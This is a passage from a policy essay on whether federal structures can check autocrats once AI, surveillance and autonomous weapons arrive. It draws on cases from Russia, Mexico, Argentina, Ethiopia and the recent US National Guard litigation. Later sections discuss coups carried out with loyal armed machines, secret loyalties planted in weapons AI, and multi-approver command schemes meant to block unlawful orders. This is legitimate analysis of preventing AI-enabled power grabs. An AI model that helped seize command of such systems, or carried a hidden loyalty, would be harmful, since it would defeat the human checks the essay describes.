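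| Brazil, 2019–22 | Police, schools, health care, taxes | 14 of 27 in 2018, including 6 uncommitted | One term | Remained a democracy |
| Venezuela from 1999 | Few | 9 of 23 in 2000, 2 in 2004 | 14 years under Chávez | Autocracy by 2003 |
| India from 2014 | Some, but open to national intervention | 8 of 29 in 2018 | Three election victories by 2024 | Autocracy by 2019, though scholars dispute this |

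The table is consistent with Kaufman and colleagues' theory but can't show that it is right, because they already knew how each case had turned out when they wrote. On their reading, both conditions hold in two countries and neither holds in the other two, so the cases can't show whether either condition alone would be enough.

Time in office is a rival explanation, since Trump and Bolsonaro each lost after one term while Chávez and Modi kept winning. Far less resistance is needed to stop a leader from capturing the state if he has only four years. State governments may have contributed to the two defeats by keeping the elections honest, but most of the voters who rejected Trump and Bolsonaro presumably had other reasons. Time in office can't be the whole explanation, though, because Chávez needed only about four years to capture the Venezuelan state.

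These four cases suggest that states with real powers and independent leaders can stop a president from stealing a close election. They offer much less evidence that such states can hold back a leader who keeps winning elections.

### Russia's governors

Russia is not in the sample because it never met the study's test for a stable democracy, but it shows how a leader can keep a federation's institutions while removing the independence that made them useful.

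The 1993 constitution gave Russia's regions a chamber of parliament and a written share of powers. Under Boris Yeltsin, many governors became powerful, and some ran their regions undemocratically. Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and set out to bring the governors under control. After the Beslan school siege in September 2004, he ended direct elections for governor, saying the country needed a more unified executive to fight terrorism.

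He restored the elections in 2012 with a "municipal filter", which requires candidates to collect signatures from local councillors. Aroney and colleagues say this screens out disloyal candidates. They cite research by Irina Busygina and Mikhail Filippov, who describe governors as agents of the centre. Moscow judges governors partly by the turnout and vote shares their regions produce. Kirill Kalinin argues that a governor can therefore use election fraud to show loyalty and win promotion.

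The arrangement also shifts blame to the regions. In March 2022, three weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, Putin made governors responsible for social and economic stability in their regions, including prices, public services, mobilisation and support for soldiers' families. The national government tightened its transfers to the regions at about the same time. Busygina and Filippov call this "autocratic federalism", in which the national government keeps political power and gives the regions the unpopular work.

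A Russian region might own its computers, police drones and AI systems and still use them as Moscow wanted, because the governor's career depends on Moscow.

### When the centre punishes resistance

James Gardner, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, doubts that democratic states can survive for long under an authoritarian national government. In *Can Federalism Protect Subnational Liberal Democracy from Central Authoritarianism?*, Gardner (2026) finds that lower governments often resist, and that authoritarian national governments tend to punish and suppress them. He expects the conflict to escalate and thinks the most likely result is competitive authoritarianism, whether the country is federal or unitary. He doesn't rule out successful resistance in particular cases, and says firmer conclusions need more research.

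In an essay for Eurac Research, an institute in northern Italy, Gardner explains why states find it harder to resist an authoritarian central government. In a democracy, a state can influence national decisions through an upper house, a friendly faction in the ruling party, or a case in an independent court. Under authoritarian rule, it loses these options. It can still withhold cooperation, defy orders or try to secede, but the central government is freer to respond with violence.

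He finds some support in ancient empires, which usually let conquered peoples govern themselves in matters that their rulers didn't care about. The Macedonians let Athens keep its democratic institutions as a façade, then abolished them after a revolt. He thinks a modern autocracy that mainly wants revenue might also leave the states alone, while an ideological one would not. His modern example is Hong Kong, where he thinks China is slowly suppressing local democracy. China says that its security law restored stability there after the violent protests of 2019. Hong Kong is weak evidence about federations, since it never had constitutionally guaranteed powers that Beijing couldn't override.

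Better evidence for Gardner comes from cities in Hungary, Poland and Turkey, where opposition parties won important local elections in 2018 and 2019. *Playbook of Subnational Illiberalism* (Begadze, 2022) describes how the national governments responded by abusing their powers to supervise and audit local authorities, squeezing local finances and moving local functions to central government. *Power of the Purse* (Ntounias, 2026) quotes Warsaw's mayor, Rafał Trzaskowski, complaining that the government was "taking away our money by changing the tax code".

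Turkey went further in March 2025, when the authorities jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's best-known rival, on corruption charges he denies. The government says its courts are independent. İmamoğlu had used local office to show voters how he would govern, as in Myerson's argument, which probably made him a more attractive target.

Hungary, Poland and Turkey are all unitary states, so their governments could take powers and money from a hostile city through ordinary legislation. This would be harder in a federation with strong constitutional guarantees. *Authoritarianism, democracy and de/centralization* (Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2023) studied federations that had moved between democracy and authoritarian rule. It found that the expected pattern of authoritarian regimes centralising and democratic ones decentralising did not always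 hold, and that a regime's ideology also made a substantial difference.

Kaufman and colleagues ask whether states can help prevent a democratic national government from becoming authoritarian, while Gardner mostly asks what happens to democratic states after it has, so both could be right. The states in the American case acted within a few weeks of 2020, while the courts and Congress were still functioning.

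### Party loyalty as a common cause

A national party can undo the separation between levels of government that a constitution creates. If the same party runs the national government and most of the states, its leader may be able to control nominations, campaign money and careers at every level. The states can then fail together as safeguards, as the German states did in 1933. Twenty-one Indian states governed by one party and its allies are therefore a much weaker safeguard than twenty-one states run independently.

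Gardner's Eurac essay makes the same point about the United States. The leader's supporters in a hostile state are a minority there, and may be willing to give up some of the state's autonomy in return for influence. Nico Steytler, writing in Fiseha and colleagues, adds that a ruling party can leave local government with little real power just by telling its own officials what to do. Ethiopia's federation, for example, long relied on a single ruling coalition to settle disputes between governments.

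American parties were once loose alliances of state organisations. According to Protect Democracy's *How did we get here*, they have become coordinated national teams that use state governments to pursue national aims, for instance by drawing electoral districts to favour their side. This polarisation makes governors in the president's party less likely to refuse him and gives opposition governors more reason to resist, since their voters and donors expect it. State resistance therefore depends on which party governs each state, and this safeguard can disappear after the opposition loses one or two elections.

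Regional parties may be less exposed to that danger. In 2018, five of the eight Indian states outside the BJP's control had governments led by parties other than the Congress party, the BJP's main national rival. A national swing against the Congress party would not necessarily have removed them. But local roots can also make such parties easier to win over with government money. Many of Brazil's smaller parties traded their votes in the national legislature for local spending, and their support helped to protect Bolsonaro from impeachment.

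### Whether federalism needs a federal culture

Aroney and colleagues think federalism needs more than a list of powers to moderate a crisis. In their view, lower governments need substantial self-rule, the levels of government must be able to coordinate, and the country needs a "federal culture", a widespread belief that power rightly belongs to several governments. They think this culture is usually the most decisive of the three and the hardest to create. Where it is missing, a leader can keep federal institutions and use them to tighten control, as Putin did.

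The idea of a federal culture helps to explain why similar constitutional texts work so differently, but it can easily become circular if we infer the culture from whether a federation resisted an autocrat. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure the culture before the crisis, perhaps by asking citizens and officials whether a governor may refuse a president's order.

Weingast's model makes the idea more precise. For example, a shared belief that the national government may not dismiss a governor could lead each group to expect others to resist a president who tried. But such a belief can only protect powers that governors already have. Venezuela's governors would still have lacked judges and money even if every citizen had strongly supported federalism.

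### What delay is worth

*Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* draws a more hopeful conclusion from Gardner's article than he does. It describes federalism as "democratic insurance" because states that fail to block an authoritarian policy may still keep opposition parties and civil society going until a political opening comes. Gardner told Gulan (2026), a Kurdish media outlet, that federalism offers no "effective ultimate defense", though it may delay the spread of authoritarianism. In his view, that depends on how the constitution divides authority, what officials want, how strong each level is and what the public thinks.

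States could help stop a takeover without winning any confrontation, by delaying it until voters can remove the leader. Suppose, for illustration, that a country votes every four years and that a leader has a 45% chance of losing each honest election. If the leader can complete a takeover within three years of winning, voters get no chance to stop it. If the states' resistance stretches it to nine years, the leader must first win two more elections, and the chance of doing so is only about 30%.

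Hungary was long the standard case of backsliding within the European Union, and ECPS's *Dr. Folsz* describes its 2026 election as making it an equally important case of democratic recovery. Opposition parties governed Budapest for years before that election, and Warsaw before Law and Justice lost power in Poland. Local office gave them money, jobs and public attention. But both countries are unitary, so their recoveries are evidence for the value of surviving opposition bases rather than for federalism in particular.

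Gardner suggests that the need to look democratic may slow autocrats more than anything else. If he is right, a leader may tolerate an opposition governor for a long time rather than cancel an election openly. In the meantime the governor can build a record, keep experienced officials employed and protect a local newspaper.

Delay by lower governments is of little use if the leader takes control of the vote count first. Venezuelans kept electing opposition governors after Chávez's allies had taken over the electoral council, but the time these governors gained helped much less. Delay helps most where lower governments run the elections themselves, or where a national electoral body stays independent while they resist.

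## Local autocrats and conflict between governments

The main objection to distributing control of AI is that power moved away from the central government may go to a local tyrant or to one side in a civil war. If the president can't dismiss governors, a governor who rigs elections or jails critics is also hard to remove.

Political scientists call undemocratic rule in a state or region of a nationally democratic country subnational authoritarianism. Gibson (2005), in *Boundary Control*, thought that the world's democracies contained hundreds of provinces ruled this way.

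### How provincial rulers keep outsiders away

Gibson borrows the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's idea that the stronger side in an unequal fight wants to keep it private, while the weaker side wants others to join in. An undemocratic governor is stronger than the local opposition but usually weaker than the national government, parties and press. The governor therefore tries to keep the conflict local, which Gibson calls boundary control, while opponents look for outside allies.

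Boundary control has three parts. The governor dominates local institutions, including courts and city governments. He becomes useful to national politicians, so they have a reason to leave the province alone. He also takes over the channels between the province and the capital, such as national funding, party nominations and the officials who monitor spending.

In Gibson's account, José Murat did all of this as governor of the Mexican state of Oaxaca. In five years he suspended or removed the authorities in 140 of its 570 municipalities, including 48 run by the opposition. Mexican governors may do this when disorder threatens a municipality and the state legislature approves, but Murat controlled the legislature. He also replaced the national officials who monitored federal funds in Oaxaca, and he delivered votes to one faction of his party. Mexico's transition to democracy made him stronger.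 Vicente Fox, who in 2000 became the first president from outside the long-ruling party, needed the governors' help and had little reason to challenge them.

Carlos Juárez first became governor of Santiago del Estero, in northern Argentina, in 1949. He and his wife, Mercedes Aragonés de Juárez, still controlled the province 50 years later. In 2002, their party won 38% of the vote but received 71% of the legislature's seats under electoral rules he had sponsored. The provincial intelligence service kept more than 40,000 secret files in a province of 800,000 people.

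Their rule began to collapse in February 2003, when a woman found the bodies of two murdered young women. Residents linked the killings to the governor's circle and held silent marches. The Catholic bishop supported them and took their case to the national justice minister, a devout Catholic. President Néstor Kirchner already distrusted Juárez for his ties to the president's rivals. In April 2004 the national government took over the province and arrested the couple. The official Kirchner put in charge said the next governor should come from the president's side, but voters chose an opposition mayor in the province's first clean election in generations.

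An earlier president, Carlos Menem, had also taken over Santiago after riots in 1993. He needed the votes that Juárez's supporters delivered, so he left their organisation in place. Both Oaxaca and Santiago got about nine-tenths of their revenue from the national government, so it could have put heavy pressure on either. National leaders could have helped the opposition years earlier, but they waited until it suited them.

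### Democracy in the American states

State governments can also weaken democracy without becoming dictatorships. In *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding*, Grumbach (2022) measured this in the United States from 2000 to 2018. His State Democracy Index combines 51 indicators, including polling station waiting times, voter registration rules, and how far electoral districts favour one party. A statistical model weights the indicators based on the patterns among them and gives each state a yearly score. Weighting all the indicators equally produced similar results.

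Grumbach compared score changes in states after they came under full Republican control with changes in other states over the same years. Republican control lowered a state's score by 0.44 to 0.48 standard deviations, nearly half the typical spread between scores. Close competition between the parties raised scores modestly, while the ideological distance between them and changes in a state's racial make-up had little effect.

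Much of the effect came from new district maps and election laws after Republican gains in 2010. In 2018, North Carolina Republicans won about 50.3% of the two-party vote for Congress and 10 of the state's 13 seats.

The result depends partly on how democracy is defined. Republicans generally defend stricter voter identification as a protection against fraud, and anyone who agrees would not lower a state's score for requiring it. Grumbach recognises the danger of building partisan views into the definition, but he rejects the idea that a fair definition must give both parties equally good scores. His measures of gerrymandering, the drawing of districts for party advantage, count a skewed map equally whichever party it helps.

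He also found that states as different as Alabama and Wisconsin took similar steps once the same party controlled them, which is a form of correlated failure. State legislatures draw the districts for the national House of Representatives, so skewed maps in several states can change which party controls it.

### Jim Crow and Little Rock

Grumbach stresses that the recent differences between states are far smaller than those under Jim Crow, the system of segregation that also kept most Black southerners from voting until the 1960s. Gibson (2013), in *Subnational Authoritarianism in the United States*, reports that national laws after the Civil War gave citizenship to four million people and the vote to more than a million. Southern states later came under Democratic control and took most of those votes away with poll taxes, literacy tests and whites-only primaries.

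Landau and his co-authors count locally chosen judges, police and election officials as obstacles to a national autocrat. But such officials ran the Jim Crow system in the South, and southern politicians had enough power in Washington to protect it. When Black leaders asked Franklin Roosevelt to support a law against lynching, he answered that southerners held key positions on most congressional committees. He feared that "they will block every bill I ask Congress to pass", as Gibson quotes him.

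The national government eventually intervened. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. In September 1957 Orval Faubus, the governor of Arkansas, used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, saying he was preventing violence. He withdrew the Guard after a federal judge ordered him to stop interfering, and on 23 September a mob of more than a thousand people forced the students to go home, according to Milestone Documents' *Executive Order 10730*.

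President Dwight Eisenhower put the Arkansas Guard under his own command the next day and sent about 1,000 army paratroopers. Many southern leaders protested that keeping order was the job of state and local officials. Eisenhower said the troops were there to stop "mob rule" from overriding the courts, not to speed up integration. The students went to class under armed protection.

The Arkansas guardsmen who had kept the students out helped to protect them after their legal commander changed. If Faubus had commanded police robots that accepted orders only from the governor, Eisenhower would have had to disable or defeat them. A separate chain of command would then have worked against a lawful president, as it did in Brazil in 1964.

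National help was late and incomplete. Federal troops had not gone to the South to keep order since Reconstruction, just after the Civil War. Faubus stayed in office and closed Little Rock's high schools the next year. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 did much more for southern democracy than the paratroopers had. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black residents registered to vote rose from about 7% in 1964 to about 60% in 1967.

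### Ethiopia without an umpire

At Little Rock, a federal court had ruled on the dispute, and the president was willing and able to enforce its orders. In Ethiopia in 2020, there was no institution that both sides accepted to settle their dispute.

Ethiopia's 1995 constitution defined the states by ethnicity and gave them a right to secede. It made the House of Federation, whose members represent ethnic groups, the sole interpreter of the constitution. The ruling coalition, led by the Tigray People's Liberation Front, had long settled disputes between governments, but it broke apart after Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in 2018. Disputes then had to go to the House, which, according to Aroney and colleagues, nobody trusted to be neutral between ethnic groups.

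The crisis began when the national government postponed the 2020 election, citing the pandemic, and the House extended the government's term. Tigray's leaders called this unconstitutional and held a regional election anyway. Each government then declared the other illegitimate. In November, Tigrayan forces attacked national army bases in the region, and Abiy ordered an offensive. He said the attack had forced him to respond, while a Tigrayan official called the attack pre-emptive self-defence.

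Aroney and colleagues estimate that the two-year war killed roughly one million people, though other estimates are much lower. Tigray had a government, experienced troops and a loyal population, most of the means of resistance that Hamilton described. These let Tigray fight a national army and made a long war possible. Ethnic division and the involvement of neighbouring Eritrea make Ethiopia an extreme case, but the United States also fought a civil war, after southern states seceded to protect slavery.

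Automated forces on both sides could make such wars more likely. Soldiers' reluctance to attack compatriots helped to end the crises in Brazil in 1961 and Moscow in 1991, and replacing soldiers with machines could remove that restraint. If each government also feared that the other could disable its machines with a sudden cyber attack, both would have a reason to strike first.

### What AI gives local rulers

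Automated police and surveillance reduce the number of people whose cooperation a governor or mayor needs, just as they do for a president. Juárez's intelligence service needed informers to collect its information and clerks to file it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) notes that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. With enough cameras and access to payment records, a small police department could keep a file on every resident.

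Local rulers may reach this point before national ones because they have fewer people to watch and don't need robots that can defeat an army. Software that identified the organisers of Santiago's marches in advance might have let Juárez stop them before the bishop or the national press became involved. But most residents now carry a camera, which makes a local scandal harder to contain than it was in 2003.

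Weapons and other dangerous capabilities raise a different problem, because their effects may cross state borders. Suppose each government holding a model that could help design biological weapons has a 1% chance each year of misusing it or having it stolen. Over ten years, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% with one holder, 40% with five and more than 99% with fifty. A small state with few security staff might well have a higher annual risk than 1%.

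Forethought's proposal to share the strongest capabilities among several independent bodies therefore can't simply be extended to every state. But a state can run its own courts, police and elections without a model that can design weapons, so it can still keep much of its independence.

### When nobody is responsible

Dividing control can also make abuse harder to trace. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems used in six countries, following each through ten stages from the original idea to its current use. They found features in democracies as well as autocracies that helped authoritarian practices, such as weakening oversight or intimidating people before they could protest.

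The most centralised systems were a police platform in Xinjiang, in western China, and a facial-recognition payment system in the Moscow metro. China justifies the first on security grounds. The Moscow authorities introduced the second to modernise payments, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

The most fragmented system belongs to Flock Safety, a private American company with licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Its customers include businesses and neighbourhood associations, which own the data from their cameras. Sania and colleagues argue that this leaves nobody clearly accountable for abuse. The company can't detect misuse by its users, and the reasons police give for their searches are often too vague to audit. Local users and federal agencies can also get around state limits on the data by sharing it informally.

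This evidence is only partly relevant to dividing control between governments, because the finding about fragmentation comes from one privately operated network. Sania and colleagues warn against generalising widely from six cases, and they did not study features that might reduce the danger. Flock's cameras have many owners, but distant police forces can search them. Sania and colleagues cite a news report about a Texas officer who searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety. Such a network has much of the reach of a national system, but no national official is accountable for it. Local systems that outsiders could search only with a court order would carry less of this risk.

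Officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems, SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam's city government built and ran to look for welfare fraud. Tests showed that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens, and that it performed worse than the city's existing process. Outside evaluators had worked with the city, so officials could cite published evidence when they cancelled it.

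### One bad state or a bad country

Suppose a country has 50 states of equal size, each with an independent 2% chance of local capture over some period. The chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The table compares this with a country where one national government holds all the power. The figures are illustrative.

| | One national government | 50 states | 50 states that are easier to capture |
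|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of capture for each government | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that at least one falls | 2% | 64% | over 99% |
| Chance that everyone lives under a captured government | 2% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Average share of people under a captured government | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Dividing power among states makes it far more likely that at least one will be captured. But if each state is as likely to be captured as the national government, the average share of people living under a captured government stays the same. Whether division is better then depends on how much each kind of capture harms the people under it. If states are five times as likely to be captured, division is better only if local capture does less than a fifth as much harm per person as national capture.

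An autocrat who captures a state or local government often does less harm than one who captures the national government, because people can move elsewhere in the country. About six million Black southerners moved to other parts of the United States between 1910 and 1970, without needing a visa. But moving costs money, and the local opposition shrinks when its members leave. Police in the state they left might also be able to track them by searching a camera network that covers other states.

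National courts and troops can also lawfully act against a governor, whereas no outsider has comparable authority over a captured national government with a large army. But they don't always intervene. Jim Crow lasted about seventy years, longer than most national dictatorships.

The calculation also assumes that states fall to autocrats independently of one another, but Grumbach's findings suggest they may not. If one party captures twenty states together, it may gain enough power over national elections to capture the country as well.

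### National rights and local independence

Defenders of distributed control can reply that a national government can protect basic rights everywhere while states keep their own police, courts and election offices. Little Rock offers some support for this. Eisenhower enforced court orders about a school and left Faubus in charge of the rest of the state's government. Franz von Papen, by contrast, removed Prussia's ministers before any court had ruled.

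If states are to check the national government while it can still act against local autocrats, someone other than the president has to decide whether a state has broken the law, probably a court whose judges neither level of government can replace at will. National action should also deal only with the violation and end when the violation does. A power to remove a whole state government is riskier, even though Argentina used one to free the province of Santiago del Estero from autocratic rule. If the national government uses such a power, the state needs a prompt and honest election under independent supervision, since the officials put in charge may favour their own party.

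Both sides also have to accept the court's decision when they lose. This willingness is part of the federal culture that Aroney and colleagues think countries build through years of political and judicial practice. The court can also weaken the protection it provides. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ended a requirement that states and counties with a history of discrimination get federal approval before changing their election rules. The majority said Congress had relied on outdated data to decide which places to cover. Critics say the ruling made it easier to restrict voting.

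A state could keep sole command of its AI police machines while national law requires secure records of every order, which judges and defence lawyers could inspect. A court might also be able to stop a particular use of the machines without giving any national official the power to direct them. The technical mechanism for this should work on only one state at a time, since a president planning a takeover could otherwise try to disable every state's police at once.

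With this arrangement, a judge could have ordered Faubus's machines away from Central High School, but that would not have got the nine students past the mob. Eisenhower needed soldiers under his own command to do that, and a president planning a takeover would have such soldiers too.

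## Who commands troops, police and autonomous weapons

James Madison thought a president could not turn the national army on the states because the states would have far more armed men. In *The Federalist 46*, reprinted in University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 12*, he estimated that no country could keep a standing army larger than a hundredth of its population. In the United States of 1788, that meant 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers at most. The states could oppose them with nearly half a million militiamen, or between 17 and 20 for every soldier.

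The active-duty armed forces have about 1.3 million people in a country of some 340 million, still well below Madison's ceiling. But the states' side has shrunk. The National Guard, which replaced the state militias, has roughly 430,000 members, and state and local police have about 800,000 sworn officers. Together they only roughly match the active forces in number. If the president takes command of the Guard, he has about 1.7 million people against 800,000 police, who have lighter weapons and ordinary duties to carry out. According to Constituting America's *Federalist No. 46*, Madison's assumption of a small standing army held for about a century and a half because the country demobilised quickly after the Civil War and the First World War.

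The number of people on each side will matter less once machines do the fighting. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of battle that shows why. If both sides can see and shoot each other, a force's strength grows with the square of its size, because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. In this model, Madison's half a million militiamen would have been about 280 times as strong as 30,000 equally good soldiers. Their real advantage would have been much smaller, because militias were worse trained and never all in one place.

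The same arithmetic applies to armed drones, but their number depends on money and factories rather than on how many citizens are willing to resist. The federal government spends roughly a trillion dollars a year on defence, about three times the entire state budget of California, the richest state.

### How the president takes command of the National Guard

States could once refuse to hand over their troops, as Connecticut did in 1812 and Kentucky in 1861. Mises Wire's *Trump's National Guard Deployments Centralize Power and Undermine Federalism*, a libertarian opinion piece, traces the loss of this power to the Dick Act of 1903, which began turning the militias into the National Guard, and a 1916 law that made it easier for presidents to call them up. Anyone who joins a state's Guard now also joins a reserve of the national Army or Air Force. The article concludes that Guard units no longer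 function independently in any meaningful way. This is an exaggeration, since governors routinely send the Guard to floods and fires, but it is close to the truth when a state is in a dispute with the president.

The Supreme Court settled the main constitutional question in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990). After some governors objected to sending their Guard troops to train in Central America, Congress passed a law in 1986 that barred governors from blocking training abroad over its location or purpose. Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, challenged the law, and the Court ruled against him unanimously. It reasoned that Guard members serve in only one role at a time, as civilians, state militia or army soldiers, and so leave the state militia when they enter federal service.

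| Force | Usual commander | Who pays | Can the president take command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard on state duty | Governor | State | Yes, if the conditions in a federal statute hold |
| Guard on federally funded state duty | Governor | Federal government | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Guard in federal service | President | Federal government | He already has it |
| State defence forces, which about 20 states keep | Governor | State | Not under the usual call-up laws. The Court in *Perpich* left open whether the Insurrection Act reaches them. |
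| State and local police | Governors, mayors and sheriffs | State and local governments | No general power to do so |

Presidents have used two main statutes to federalise the Guard against a governor's wishes. One is section 12406 of the federal military code, which covers invasion, rebellion, and cases where the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws" (Somin, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*).

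The other is the much stronger Insurrection Act, which Dwight Eisenhower invoked at Little Rock. It lets the president use both the Guard and the regular military. One of its three main provisions requires a request from the state, but the other two don't. They apply when, for example, unlawful obstructions make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The Insurrection Act is an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, which forbids soldiers to enforce the law unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it.

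### Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago

In June 2025, protests broke out in Los Angeles against federal immigration raids, and some demonstrators threw rocks at officers and damaged property. President Trump sent 700 marines and called 4,000 members of California's National Guard into federal service over the objections of Governor Gavin Newsom, saying the Guard would protect federal staff and buildings. The Guard deployed on 8 June and the state sued the next day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). Judge Charles Breyer of that court ruled against the president on 12 June, but a federal appeals court suspended his order a week later.

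Section 12406 requires call-up orders to go through the governor. The defence secretary sent them to the adjutant general, the officer who runs California's National Guard. The Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, found that this probably met the requirement, because California law allows the adjutant general to issue orders in the governor's name. On that reading, the president could take control of the state's Guard troops without any action by Governor Newsom.

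Trump used the same section in Portland, Oregon, that autumn. A district judge blocked the deployment, and Ninth Circuit judges suspended her order too. Their decision relied partly on figures that the Justice Department later admitted were false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026).

On 4 October President Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard for Chicago. Members of the Texas Guard followed a day later, with the approval of their Republican governor, Greg Abbott. Shoran and Hardy point out in *How Trump's expansion of federal power threatens states' authority* that Abbott had championed state autonomy while Joe Biden was president. Oklahoma's Republican governor, Kevin Stitt, objected that his voters "would lose their mind" if a Democratic state sent troops there.

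The administration said that violent protesters were obstructing and assaulting immigration officers, and that judges should defer to the president's assessment. Illinois and Chicago replied that none of the statute's conditions applied. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Illinois v. Trump* (2025), they also relied on the Posse Comitatus Act and the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution doesn't give the federal government. The lower courts let the Illinois troops remain in federal service but barred their deployment.

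In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against the administration on 23 December. The ruling depended on the meaning of "regular forces". The administration said the phrase meant civilian officers such as immigration agents, but the majority thought it probably meant the regular military. On that reading, a president can federalize the National Guard only when unable to enforce the law even with the military. The majority thought this condition could apply only where the military could lawfully enforce the law. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids that, and the administration had not identified an exception that covered Illinois.

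This was a preliminary ruling about what the law "likely" means. The Court did not decide how far judges may question a president's account of the facts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He worried that the majority's reading would presumably stop the president from using this section to send the Guard in an emergency, such as a mob about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia when the police are outnumbered and the army is too far away.

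Trump then withdrew the federalised troops from all three cities. He said he would "come back, perhaps in a much different and stronger form", according to Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*.

On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one against Trump in the Los Angeles case, with one of his appointees in the majority. The majority found that sporadic violence at protests was not a rebellion, which would need an armed, organised uprising against the government as a whole. They also held that taking control of California's National Guard had violated the state's rights under the Tenth Amendment, according to RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026). The administration had tried to drop its appeal before the ruling. The dissenting judge, also a Trump appointee, thought the court should have allowed this, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National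 Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*.

The ruling came more than sixteen months after the troops arrived and ten months after they were ordered to leave. It should make another such deployment harder, because it binds future Ninth Circuit panels. A Guard deployment in Washington, D.C., was still under way that month on a different legal basis, according to UA.News' *US court rules Trump's California National Guard deployment unlawful*. The capital is not a state, and its Guard always answers to the president.

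The states deserve some credit in these cases. They had their own lawyers and their own legal claim to the troops, and they sued within days. But the governors depended on federal judges to rule for them and on the president to comply, which he did. In Illinois the first court orders kept the troops mostly off the streets during the case, but in California an early ruling went against the state, and some troops stayed for six months.

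Justice Kavanaugh warned that the Supreme Court's reasoning could lead presidents to use the regular military more. According to Just Security, this would be awkward because the administration had told the Court that regular soldiers were a poor choice for Chicago, since they train to destroy enemies, whereas Guard members have local knowledge and ties to the community. Those ties, which robots lack, might also lead Guard members to refuse an unlawful order.

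The federal government doesn't have to call up immigration agents before deploying them. In January 2026, agents in Minneapolis shot and killed two US citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, who had been observing their operations. Federal officials said the agents had acted in self-defence and called both Good and Pretti domestic terrorists. Huq and Clopton's *Agonistic Federalism* finds no apparent evidence for that label and reports that federal agencies blocked state and local investigations. State prosecution is a much weaker deterrent if state detectives can't examine the evidence, and it would not deter autonomous weapons.

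### Splitting command of armed machines

Forethought wants a rule that no one person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and suggests two ways to achieve this. The armed forces could give each junior officer a small group of machines, so that a general or president could direct a large number only by persuading many officers. Alternatively, machines could act in large groups but accept major orders only after several senior people had approved them, perhaps with a court able to veto an unlawful order.

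The first method, dividing the machines among several commanders, depends on how many each one controls. If Tom Davidson is right that loyal machines making up a tenth of the forces might be enough for a coup, dividing them among five commanders still leaves each with too many. The limit also has to apply locally, because a commander with 1% of the country's machines might control most of those in the capital.

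The second method must stop unlawful orders but also let lawful ones through quickly. Suppose there are five approvers who decide independently. Each has a 20% chance of approving an unlawful order and a 90% chance of being reachable and approving a lawful one in an emergency.

| Approvals needed | Unlawful order goes through | Lawful order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 67% | Over 99% |
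| Three of five | 6% | 99% |
| All five | 0.03% | 59% |

Requiring approval from three of five people looks like a good compromise, but the figures no longer hold if the president can replace those who refuse. In October 1973 Richard Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. His attorney general and deputy attorney general both refused and left office, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that same evening. Some of the approvers should therefore be people the president can't remove. Forethought's examples are senior officials and courts. Governors could also serve, though a governor loyal to the president would add little protection.

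Forethought also wants armed forces to buy from several suppliers, so that sabotage by one company would not be enough for a coup. The suppliers must use AI from different developers, or a secret loyalty or careless flaw could still end up in every weapon. Buying this way would cost more, because each type of machine needs its own spare parts and training. The limits should also cover ordinary robots that somebody could quickly convert into weapons.

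### What a state would need to run its own machines

Police mostly use robots and drones for bomb disposal or as flying cameras. In 2016, however, Dallas police used a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers. San Francisco's city legislators voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. People steer these machines. An AI-run force that could still protect a courthouse or a vote-counting centre after the president turned against the state would be very different from them.

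A state with its own autonomous machines would first need a separate legal chain of command for them. The National Guard is a poor choice to run them, because the president can federalise Guard units and the military equipment that Washington issues to them remains federal property. State police are a better choice. State law would have to specify who can give orders and for what purposes, and should probably require a second approval, for instance from a state judge, so that the governor can't misuse the machines either. California's experience with its adjutant general also suggests letting nobody else give orders in the governor's name. These safeguards wouldn't be completely secure, because Congress has the constitutional power to provide for calling up the militia and might try to extend the call-up laws to police machines.

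Maintenance could decide how long a state holds out. Suppose it has 200 drones and loses 5% of the working ones each week because the only supplier of spare parts has stopped deliveries. About 120 would still fly after ten weeks, but only about 50 after six months. A stock of parts and technicians on the state payroll would get the state through a short crisis, but a president who was willing to wait could probably outlast its supplies.

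Autonomous weapons also need communications and navigation. The US Space Force runs the GPS satellites, and federal agencies control the airspace and license radio frequencies. A state could build its own radio network and buy drones that navigate by camera when they lose the satellite signal. Federal forces could still jam the radio links, so the drones should also be able to finish a simple task, such as returning to base, without any connection.

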